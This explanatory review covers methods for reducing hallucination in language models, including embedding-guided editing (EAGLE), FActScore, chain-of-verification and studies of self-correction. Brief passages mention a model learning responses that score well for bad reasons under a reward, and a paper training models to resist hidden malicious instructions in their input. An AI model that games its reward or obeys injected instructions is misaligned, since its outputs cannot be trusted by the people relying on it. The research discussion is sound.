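# Embedding-driven feedback and other signals for reducing hallucination in generated text

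## Hallucination, embeddings and feedback: what the terms mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. It learns that distribution from a very large body of text. Training favours likely continuations, which can be false. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) points out that making the model bigger does not remove the problem, because the training objective does not enforce correctness at any size. The resulting false or unsupported statements are called hallucinations.

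Most proposals for reducing hallucination compute a signal about whether the text is going wrong, then use it to change either the text or the model. They differ in where the signal comes from. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that a computer can measure how alike they are. Others use the model's own check of its draft, outside documents, or the numbers inside the model while it writes.

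### Factuality and faithfulness

In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define hallucination as fluent, grammatical output that is factually inaccurate or that lacks support in external evidence. These are separate failings of factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with a particular text the model had to work from, such as an article it had to summarise.

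An example from the survey shows the difference between factuality and faithfulness. A source text names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but contains nothing about when she wrote it. When a user asks who the author is, the model names Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but it is not in the source, so the answer can be factual and still unfaithful. A summary that repeats an error in a newspaper article is faithful to the article but false. Any signal that compares a response with a source therefore primarily measures faithfulness, and it is evidence of truth only to the extent that the source is correct.

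Researchers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination, but they use the terms inconsistently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text in the prompt. For Alansari and Luqman, an extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source text does not contain, so the 1797 date counts as one even if it is true. Chen and colleagues use the term for output that cannot be verified against the model's training data, and in practice they test for false claims about the world. A method that "reduces extrinsic hallucination" may therefore reduce either additions to the source text or false claims about the world.

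### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding. To compare two embeddings **a** and **b**, people usually compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The dot product **a** · **b** multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The length ‖**a**‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose an encoder maps "The cat slept on the sofa" to (1, 2, 2) and "A kitten napped on the couch" to (2, 1, 2). The dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8, and each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The cosine similarity is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. If the encoder maps "Interest rates rose in March" to (2, −2, 1), the dot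 product with the first sentence is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the cosine similarity is also 0.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so doubling every entry of a vector doesn't change its similarity to other vectors. When all vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so ranking texts by distance or by angle gives the same order. This is why people use the terms embedding "distance" and "similarity" more or less interchangeably.

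The word "embedding" covers three different objects, though, and an argument about one of them need not hold for the others.

The sentences about the cat illustrate the output of a text encoder. A common way to train an encoder is to take pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the encoder until it places related texts close together and randomly paired texts far apart. Closeness then reflects shared topic and meaning, as far as the training pairs capture them. The basic method doesn't label texts as true or false.

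A behavioural embedding is learned from what people rated or chose. For example, a film service can fit one vector to each viewer and one to each film so that their dot product approximates the rating the viewer would give. A viewer at (2, 1) and a film at (1.5, 1) yield 2×1.5 + 1×1 = 4, or four stars. Two films end up close together if the same people like them, even if their plots have nothing in common. The calculation doesn't use the content of the films or take into account whether any of it is accurate.

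Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then transforms one after another. Training shapes activations to help predict the next token, and any information they hold about truth is a by-product. Researchers try to read out this information with small classifiers called probes.

Encoder outputs and activations overlap, because many text encoders are language models that have been trained further, and their embedding is an average of their last layer's activations. The more important difference is which model produces the numbers. A separate encoder receives only the finished text, while the activations of the model that wrote it could also carry information that the text doesn't show, such as signs of uncertainty.

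### Two moments for feedback

Feedback can act while the model is writing a response. The simplest use is revision, in which a signal flags a passage and the model rewrites it. Another is best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n responses and a scoring function picks the best. If the model gets a question right in 30% of its samples, the chance that at least one of eight samples is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, and a perfect scorer would find it. If the model never gets the question right, extra samples don't help and it should decline to answer. A signal can trigger this by replacing a low-scoring answer with "I don't know". These methods all require computation on every response and don't change the model.

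The other moment is training. In reinforcement learning the model generates responses, a reward function gives each a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Chen and colleagues write out the standard objective, which is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the model π_θ generates, and r(x, y) is the reward. E denotes the average over prompts and responses. The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the trained model has drifted from π_ref, a fixed reference copy, usually the model at the start of this training. For a given prompt, the divergence is the average of log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses from the trained model. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The coefficient β sets how heavily drift is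 penalized.

The penalty exists because a model trained on the reward alone can lose other skills or learn to give responses that score well for bad reasons. Suppose, for example, that on some question the reference model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and declines 20% of the time, and that the reward is 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for declining. Training that swaps these proportions raises the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼, or about 0.83. The change is worth making with β = 0.1, where the penalty is about 0.08, but not with β = 1, where the penalty is larger than the gain.

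The best possible distribution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). In the toy case, a model with this distribution declines about 40% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 for one model and 0.003 for a smaller one, which is a weak restraint compared with the values in this example. They also stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their general ability tests.

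Any feedback signal enters the formula only as a numerical reward, so a false response that the reward function wrongly scores at 1 gets the same boost as a true one.

### Entailment scores and factual precision

Cosine similarity is symmetric, meaning the similarity of **a** to **b** equals that of **b** to **a**, but one text can support another without the reverse being true. For example, "Austen wrote the novel in Hampshire" implies "Austen wrote the novel", but not the reverse. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging this kind of relation. An NLI classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns probabilities to three options: the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The entailment score is the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise.

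Given the premise "*Pride and Prejudice* is a novel by Jane Austen", a good classifier should give a high entailment score to "Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*". It should label "Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" as a contradiction and the remark about 1797 as neither. An entailment score therefore measures faithfulness to the premise, and it measures factuality only when the premise is reliable evidence about the world.

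A long response mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on all of it is crude. The usual remedy is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits the response into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. For each claim, it retrieves relevant passages from a trusted collection and judges whether they support the claim. Factual precision is the share of claims that the passages support.

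The sentence "Jane Austen, born in Hampshire in 1775, wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and died in Bath" contains four atomic claims: the place of birth, the year, the authorship and the place of death. Austen died in Winchester, so three of the four claims are true and factual precision is 75%. In their version of the procedure, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract claims. They retrieved the ten most relevant 100-word chunks about the subject and used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge each claim against them.

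Factual precision has several weaknesses. A response with one safe claim scores 100%, so the measure has to be paired with some count of how much the response contains. Every claim has equal weight, whether it concerns a drug dose or a middle name. And a true claim counts as unsupported if the retrieved passages don't mention it. This last problem is one reason to check for contradictions instead. Chen and colleagues do this with a training reward that is 1 unless the retrieved documents contradict the response. However, this reward doesn't penalize invented claims that the documents don't address.

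The denominator of a "hallucination rate" also varies. For long responses, Chen and colleagues report the share of atomic claims that fail, which is one minus factual precision. For short questions, they report wrong answers as a share of all questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining, and they built a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. The test's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16 is wrong on 24% of questions, but its hallucination rate on this definition is 24/40, or 60%. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer instead of guessing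 wrong. The lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

By this measure OpenAI's newest models still guess more often than they abstain. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions, which models answer without web search. In November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum reasoning effort. In September Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with accuracy up 4 points. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore looks somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra, but the November article refers to version 1.1 of the test, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. OpenAI's rates are also not typical of every leading model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the top AA-Omniscience score in late October,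 according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported that it was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate on benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test closer to everyday use, based on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that error rates on such hard cases are much higher than in production. It did not specify whether the model could search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a much lower figure of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but this appears to count misleading claims about the model's own capabilities rather than factual errors about the world.

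## The view that steering by an embedding space can reduce hallucination

The proposal to use embeddings against hallucination comes from a paper about inventing films, *Embedding-Aligned Language Models* (2024). In it, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues at Google asked whether an existing embedding space, such as a film recommender's, could also guide what a language model writes. Their system, EAGLE (embedding-aligned guided language), edits a text in steps so that the embedding of the result scores well on a formula the designer chooses.

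The paper's experiments use the formula to find "content gaps", which are things that don't exist yet but that users would probably like, such as a film nobody has made. EAGLE's task is to describe such an item to someone who might create it. The remark about hallucination is a single sentence in the paper's review of related work.

### How EAGLE steers a language model

The researchers started with MovieLens 25M, a public dataset of 25 million ratings that 162,541 users gave to 62,423 films. From the ratings they fitted a behavioural embedding for each user and each film. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote a description of each film, with a plot, five reasons to like it and five reasons to dislike it. The team then fine-tuned a small Gemini model (3.25 billion parameters) as the encoder E, which predicts a film's behavioural embedding from its description. E can therefore place a film in the embedding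 space even if the film doesn't exist and so has no ratings.

One run of EAGLE goes like this:

1. The run starts from the description of a real film and a written profile of one user's tastes.
2. A second small Gemini model, the agent, writes an edit, such as "add a rival for the hero" or "make the ending more hopeful".
3. A large language model, which stays fixed throughout training, applies the edit and rewrites the description.
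4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the agent has made H edits. The researchers used H = 5.
5. The encoder turns the final description x into an embedding E(x), and a utility function U turns the embedding into a reward, r = U(E(x)). Earlier drafts earn nothing.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then trains the agent to choose edits that lead to high rewards. This training does not change the large model that writes the descriptions, so that model is no more or less truthful than before. EAGLE only affects the instructions that model receives.

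For a film at z and a user at z_u, the utility is

U(z) = z_u · z + λ Σ ‖z − z_m‖

where the sum runs over the three existing films nearest to z. The first term is the predicted rating. The second rewards distance from films that already exist, and λ, a positive number, sets how much novelty is worth.

In the earlier example, the viewer at (2, 1) had a predicted rating of 4 for a film at (1.5, 1). Suppose EAGLE turns that film into version A, which the encoder places at (1.8, 1). The predicted rating is now 2×1.8 + 1×1 = 4.6. If the three nearest existing films are at (1.5, 1), (1.8, 0.6) and (1.4, 0.7), they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 away, or 1.2 in total. With λ = 0.5, the utility is 4.6 + 0.5×1.2 = 5.2. Version B lands at (1, 2.7), where the predicted rating is slightly higher at 4.7, but three existing films are each only 0.1 away. Its utility is 4.7 + 0.5×0.3 = 4.85, which is lower than A's.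 With λ = 0.1, B has the higher utility, at 4.73 to A's 4.72. The choice of λ can therefore change which version ranks higher, but the paper's tables of training settings don't list its value.

### Why search in text

Another approach, which might seem simpler, is to calculate the best point in the embedding space and translate it into words. An earlier paper from much the same team, *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023), introduced a method that can do this, called the embedding language model (ELM). It adds a small network, the adapter, that converts an outside embedding into the format of the model's own token embeddings. A prompt can then mix ordinary words with a vector, as in "describe the plot of the film [vector]", and the researchers train the model to answer such prompts.

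Steering can go wrong because real texts occupy only part of the embedding space. In the toy example, the predicted rating keeps growing as a film moves further in the direction (2, 1). At (20, 10) it reaches 50, although the maximum rating is 5. No film belongs there, but a decoder would still write a description if given that point. Searching only near existing films makes this less likely, but it limits how novel the results can be. Behavioural embeddings may also contain too little about a film's content for a decoder to describe it well.

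EAGLE avoids the first problem because every point it scores comes from a text that the large model wrote. It needs only an encoder, which is usually easier to train than a decoder. But it can reach only the points that some sequence of edits leads to, and parts of the embedding space may not correspond to any edit describable in words.

The choice of edits therefore matters a lot. Gemini Ultra proposed 100 for each film, half of them tailored to a user. Many of these push a description in much the same direction, so an agent that learned to imitate all of them equally would neglect edits that lead in other directions. To prevent this, the team used G-optimal design, a statistical method for designing experiments. Let z_a be the embedding that edit a leads to and q_a the probability of choosing it, and let M be the sum of q_a z_a z_aᵀ over all edits. The design picks the probabilities that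 minimize the largest value of z_aᵀ M⁻¹ z_a. This value is large when the agent seldom explores the direction in which edit a leads.

For instance, suppose three edits lead to (1, 0) and a fourth leads to (0, 1). If the agent picks all four equally often, the value is 4/3 for each of the first three and 4 for the fourth. If it instead picks the fourth half the time, every value is 2, which is the lowest maximum possible in two dimensions. In practice, the researchers used an approximation, drawing random sets of ten edits until one met their criterion. They then trained the agent to imitate that set before reinforcement learning began.

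### How well EAGLE works on films

The team compared the systems using their utility scores and the opinions of 124 paid raters. Each rater saw a user's profile and two descriptions in random order, one of a real film and one of its altered version, and said which film the user would prefer to watch.

| System | Utility | Raters who preferred the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELM as decoder | 0.57 | 31% |
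| Agent before reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 51% |
| EAGLE | 0.74 | 76% |
| EAGLE, trained and tested with Gemini Ultra | 0.80 | 74% |
| EAGLE, tested with GPT-4 | 0.65 | 86% |
| EAGLE, with bundles of edits as an extra option | 0.74 | 88% |

The agents in the table all used G-optimal design. An agent that started with all 100 edits weighted equally reached a utility of only 0.65, and one that started from the edits with the best immediate result reached 0.69. Personalised edits mattered even more, since utility fell to 0.56 without them.

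EAGLE clearly beats ELM on both measures, and reinforcement learning clearly improves the agent. But while EAGLE raised average utility by about 30% for films with low original ratings, it lowered it by about 5% for films that users had already rated highly, such as 4 or 5. Tennenholtz and colleagues expected this because the rating scale stops at 5, and they suggest offering a new version only when it scores higher than the original.

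Less encouragingly, the table also shows that raters sometimes preferred output with lower utility. With GPT-4 as the large model, utility fell to 0.65 but raters liked the results more. Before reinforcement learning, the agent had lower utility than ELM, but more raters preferred its films. Perhaps GPT-4 and Gemini make descriptions appealing in ways that the encoder doesn't capture. The researchers fitted these embeddings to predict people's preferences, not truth, and the embedding score is only a rough guide even to those preferences.

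### Where the hallucination claim comes from

The sentence presents embedding-driven guidance as another form of feedback that "can further improve creative LLM generation, and potentially reduce hallucination". It cites three works, none of which steers a model by an embedding space: chain-of-verification, in which a model checks its own draft; a reward model for image descriptions that Gunjal and colleagues trained on human labels; and HaluEval, a benchmark for recognising hallucinated text.

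Read charitably, the citations support the broader and reasonable point that some kind of feedback can reduce hallucination. But in chain-of-verification and Gunjal's reward model, the feedback comes from judgments about whether statements are correct, while EAGLE's comes from film ratings. The argument by analogy is incomplete without some reason to think that ratings, or whatever else an embedding represents, carry similar information.

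The experiments don't test whether steering by an embedding space reduces hallucination. The models describe films that don't exist, so raters have no facts to check the plots against. The prompt to the large model even calls for a plot "notably different" from the original. Raters did say whether they thought each film was real, but the reported scores cover only their preferences and how different the two films seemed. Even if those answers were available, they would measure how plausible an invented film is, which is almost the reverse of what a test of hallucination should measure.

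Some of the sample outputs show that the utility has little to do with accuracy. *Black Hawk Down* is about a real US military raid in Mogadishu, and Gemini's description of it lists historical accuracy among the reasons to like it. EAGLE's version takes place in 2023 and has an invented captain and informant, and Gemini lists a lack of historical accuracy among the reasons to dislike it. The utility function doesn't penalise such inaccuracies, which are fine in a film pitch.

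The paper's second dataset is more worrying because it contains descriptions of real clothing, shoes and jewellery on Amazon. EAGLE added a blend of "sustainably sourced pima cotton and silk" to the description of a pair of leggings, and fair labour practices throughout the supply chain to the description of a shirt. Average utility on this dataset rose from 0.45 to 0.69. The edits are meant as suggestions for redesigning the products, so they aren't hallucinations if a manufacturer reads them that way. But if a shop published the new text for the existing leggings, it would be false and its utility score would be the same.

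The abstract calls the work a step towards "controlled and grounded text generation". "Grounded" here means consistent with the embedding data, and a false description can be consistent with that data. An appendix on societal impact recommends adding fact-checking to prevent misinformation, so the team apparently didn't expect embedding guidance to prevent it alone.

### The strongest case for the claim

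EAGLE's film experiments are a poor test of this idea. For a better one, suppose a pharmacy wants a language model to explain medicines to patients and has a verified leaflet for each medicine. It could embed the leaflet as a point z* and replace EAGLE's utility with U(z) = −‖z − z*‖, which is highest when the explanation's embedding matches the leaflet's. The agent would then learn edits that bring the explanation closer to the leaflet. This reverses the novelty term in EAGLE's utility, which rewards moving away from what already exists.

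One advantage of the signal is that it would be dense, meaning it gives partial credit instead of only pass or fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) makes this case for a different task, teaching models languages with little training text. Its main reward is based on the cosine similarity s between the output and a reference text. Outputs at or below a threshold τ get nothing, and the rest get (s − τ)/(1 − τ). With a threshold of 0.6, a similarity of 0.7 earns 0.25 and one of 0.9 earns 0.75. A good paraphrase can earn nearly as much as an exact copy, and the model can learn from small improvements.

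The signal also takes little compute. Scoring a draft takes one pass through an encoder, whereas measuring factual precision takes several steps for every claim. Training EAGLE took five to seven days on the equivalent of 16 A100 chips, but the scoring formula probably accounted for little of this, since a large model had to rewrite a film description at every step. The signal is also based on data about the domain. A company may have spent years collecting ratings, purchases or documents, and an embedding makes them usable without new human labels.

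Dense feedback may be less useful than it sounds, since partial credit helps only if it goes to the right texts. Chen and colleagues found that their binary contradiction check reduced hallucination more effectively than graded rewards such as VeriScore, which also check claims against evidence.

The whole case depends on one premise: false text must land measurably further from the reference than true text does. For a true explanation x⁺ and a false one x⁻ of the same medicine, this means

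‖E(x⁻) − z*‖ > ‖E(x⁺) − z*‖

and the gap has to be larger than the differences that harmless changes of wording produce. Otherwise the agent could earn more by copying the leaflet's phrasing around a wrong dose than by stating the right dose in plain language.

With behavioural embeddings, the premise holds only for facts that affect people's choices. If a description wrongly presents a horror film as a family comedy, the encoder should predict quite different ratings and place the description elsewhere. The predicted ratings should not change if the description only gets the name of the hero's sister wrong. An encoder trained on the meaning of text is more likely to detect both errors, so the pharmacy should use one.

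### Later work on embedding decoders and rewards

No follow-up to EAGLE appears to measure factuality. The nearest evidence comes from ELM and its successors, which also tie generated text to a point in an embedding space.

To evaluate ELM, Tennenholtz and colleagues embedded its output and measured the cosine similarity to the original input vector, which they call semantic consistency. They reasoned that a description true to its source should have an embedding close to the original vector. That may well be right, but the claim about reducing hallucination depends on the converse, that a description whose embedding is close to the original vector must be true.

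The ELM results suggest that cosine similarity and human ratings of consistency can differ widely. The researchers gave ELM 24 tasks using embeddings of film plots and reviews, and 100 raters scored the output from 0 to 1 for consistency with the plot. When ELM listed similarities between two films, cosine similarity was 0.86 but the raters' score was only 0.37. When it explained what a film had in common with its nearest neighbour, cosine similarity was 0.77, the lowest of any task, but the raters' score was 0.91. Across all 24 tasks, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.34. However, these are averages for different kinds of writing, so they don't show how well cosine similarity would rank two answers to the same question.

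In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding language model on clinical trial abstracts and had it reconstruct unseen abstracts from their embeddings alone. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to the originals. A language model then judged whether each reconstruction described the same trial, with the same condition, study design, treatment and kind of patient, and the average score was 0.34 out of 1.

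The errors are the sort that matter in medicine. In one abstract, 463 patients became 1,000, and in another, the antibiotic telithromycin became clarithromycin. "Daily interruption of sedation" became "daily sedation", which is close to the opposite treatment. The text read well throughout, scoring 0.92 for fluency.

This result doesn't quite refute the premise. An original abstract has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the generated abstracts average 0.86. Factual errors could account for some of that gap, and so could harmless rewording, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Embeddings of trials also clearly contain some facts. When Ondov and colleagues shifted an embedding in a direction associated with the patients' age or sex, the patients in the generated abstract changed to match. But generated abstracts can evidently average 0.86 and still get much of a trial wrong.

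The same model could also describe trials that never took place, so a text can fit an embedding space very well and still be false. The researchers averaged the embeddings of two real abstracts and decoded the result, much as EAGLE searches for films in the gaps between existing ones. Two medically trained members of the team compared 50 of these invented abstracts with real ones and mistook the invented abstract for the real one 44% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

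Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) faced a similar evaluation problem in *MapExplorer*. They generated text for an empty spot on a two-dimensional map of existing texts and compared it with a real text they had held back. They argued that a single similarity score can't show which ideas a text includes or whether it contains unwanted statements. So they split both texts into atomic statements and checked entailment in each direction. This gives the share of generated statements that the reference supports, which is a form of factual precision, and the share of the reference's statements that appear in the generated text.

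Researchers who use embeddings as training rewards have also made adjustments. *Kongzi* (2025), which describes a language model for history, comes closest to using embeddings to reward factuality. Its method extracts a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, from both the model's answer and the correct answer. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two graphs' embeddings. Removing the wording should make factual differences stand out more. The method also requires a correct answer for every training question, which the pharmacy would have but most chatbot users would not.

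*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses separate rewards for similarity to a reference and for correctness. It trains a model to write statements of a group's consensus even when the input contains hidden malicious instructions. The first reward measures how close the statement's embedding is to that of a reference statement written without the attack, relative to the average embedding of 3,000 other consensus statements. This average serves as a baseline because an encoder may give all statements of this type somewhat similar embeddings. The second reward is 1 if the statement matches what the majority wanted and 0 otherwise. It would be redundant if getting the majority wrong always moved a statement far enough from the reference.

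## The view that a model can check its own draft

In chain-of-verification, one of the three works that the Google team cited, a language model writes a draft, answers questions about the draft's claims and then revises it. The feedback signal is disagreement between the draft and the answers, and the method uses neither an embedding space nor an outside source. If the draft says a politician was born in New York, but the model answers "Boston" when asked separately, at least one of the two is wrong.

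### How chain-of-verification works

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps, all of which use the same model:

1. The model drafts a response as usual.
2. Given the request and the draft, the model writes questions that test the draft's factual claims.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Given the draft, the questions and the answers, the model writes a revised response.

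The method needs no training, only prompts with a few worked examples. In step 4 the prompt attributes the answers to "another source", although they come from the same model.

The paper illustrates the method with a request for politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's list included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The verification questions cover each person's birthplace, and the answers are Chicago, Queens in New York City, and Boston. The revised list therefore drops Clinton and Bloomberg and keeps Trump. Although ChatGPT could already give the right birthplaces, it still named Clinton and Bloomberg when the researchers reworded the original request.

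The researchers tried four versions of step 3, which differ mainly in what the prompt includes when the model answers. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in the prompt, so it can repeat the draft's mistakes. The two-step version puts all the questions together in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so one wrong answer can't influence the next.

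The factor-and-revise version also asks each question separately, then adds a prompt in which the model compares the answer with the draft and labels the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The paper's own example shows how this comparison can go wrong. A draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, the question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Dhuliawala and colleagues write that the model should detect an inconsistency here, but both dates are right because they belong to different events.

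### Results on Llama 65B

The results come from Llama 65B, an open model from 2023 far weaker than current ones. The table gives precision, the share of listed names that are right, for questions built from the Wikidata database, such as a request for politicians born in Boston. It also gives FActScore, or factual precision, for biographies. A dash means the researchers reported no figure.

| Version | What the model sees while it answers | Precision on lists | FActScore | Facts per biography |
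| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | – | 0.17 | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Joint | Draft, questions, earlier answers | 0.29 | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Two-step | Questions, earlier answers | 0.36 | – | – |
| Factored | One question | 0.32 | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Factor-and-revise | One question | – | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Precision on the lists doubled because the model deleted names. The average list went from 0.59 right and 2.95 wrong names to 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong, so the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names relatively small, but the final list averaged only about one name, when roughly 600 people typically qualified.

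The trade-off is much better for the biographies. If 55.9% of 16.6 facts have support, the average draft contains about 9.3 supported facts and 7.3 unsupported ones. After factor-and-revise, it contains about 8.8 and 3.5, so revision removes about half of the unsupported facts and only about half of one supported fact. This put Llama 65B ahead of ChatGPT, which scored 58.7, and even PerplexityAI, a service that searches for sources, which scored 61.6. PerplexityAI was still better on very rare facts.

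The method can also add correct information. In the third test, the model answered 418 questions from memory. Each question, such as who invented the printing press and in what year, had several short answers. The factored version raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.39 to 0.48. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50, and recall, the share of the right answers that the response included, rose from 0.38 to 0.46.

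### Why separate questions get better answers

The method is based on the idea that a model may answer a narrow question correctly even if it got the same fact wrong in a longer response. On the Wikidata lists, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a fourfold gain in accuracy.

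A rough calculation shows that a checker with 70% accuracy can help a lot when most of the draft is wrong. Suppose a draft has 100 names, of which 17 are right. The model confirms 70% of the right names, or about 12. If it also wrongly confirms 30% of the other 83, or about 25, precision rises from 17% to 12/37, or 32%, which happens to match the factored version's score.

The gap is probably due in part to the direction of the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked about each in both directions. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. An article about Michael Bloomberg presumably gives his name before his birthplace, so "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" is a direct question, while a request for politicians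 born in a given city is a reverse one. Among facts that GPT-5 had stored, it could recall 82.9% for direct questions and 74% for reverse ones without thinking first. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder for the models than direct ones. Chain-of-verification turns the harder reverse question into several easier direct ones.

The wording of the questions also matters. On a harder set of lists, with requests such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films", the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. The difference is small and the set has only 55 requests, but ChatGPT's answers suggest a reason for it. ChatGPT correctly answered July 29, 1957 when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27. A yes/no question repeats the doubtful claim, and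 the model tends to agree with it, while an open question makes the model produce the fact itself. In the joint version, where the model can see the draft anyway, open and yes/no questions scored the same.

### The case against self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without outside information. After one round on grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% for GPT-4 and from 62.0% to 43.5% for Llama 2. On common-sense multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Many of the wrong options looked relevant, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model towards them.

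In earlier studies that found self-correction helped, researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths problems with the same help, but without it, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give a formula for this trade-off. They derived it for a checker that consults chemical databases, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that checks itself. The error rate after checking is

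e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e₀)φρ

where e₀ is the error rate before checking, r_d is the share of errors that the check detects, and r_p is the share of detected errors that the revision repairs. The second term is the damage: φ is the share of right claims that the check wrongly flags, and ρ is the share of those that the revision makes wrong.

Suppose a check detects half of all errors, and the model repairs 60% of these. The check also flags 10% of correct claims, and the model spoils 30% of those. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the error rate falls to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 16.4%. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, it rises to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 6.4%. The same check helps the weaker model but harms the stronger one because the stronger model has more correct answers to spoil. This may be why GPT-4 got worse at maths problems that it nearly always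 solved. It can't explain the results for Llama 2, which had plenty of errors to fix but evidently spoiled many correct answers.

Huang and colleagues also argue that researchers should compare self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation. In one test, a debate among copies of a model used nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare their method with voting or repeated sampling, so their results don't show how much of the gain simpler methods could match.

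The natural reply to Huang and colleagues is that their models could see the first answer while reviewing it. In chain-of-verification, the model answers a different, easier question without seeing its draft. This also answers their question of why the model doesn't get it right the first time. A model can fail to list the politicians born in a given city but still correctly state where each one was born.

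The reply is only partly right about hiding the draft, because specific questions seem to account for more of the gain, at least on the Wikidata lists. Precision there rose by 12 points in the joint version, which keeps the draft in view, and by another 7 in the two-step version, which hides it. It also matters that Huang and colleagues mostly tested reasoning, because there isn't always an easier question that would expose a wrong step in a maths problem.

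There is better evidence that a model's own text makes errors harder to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 is 3", into either a user's message or the model's own reply. He measured the blind spot, which is the relative drop in accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. At that level, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes recovers from only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%, so they often could correct the mistake.

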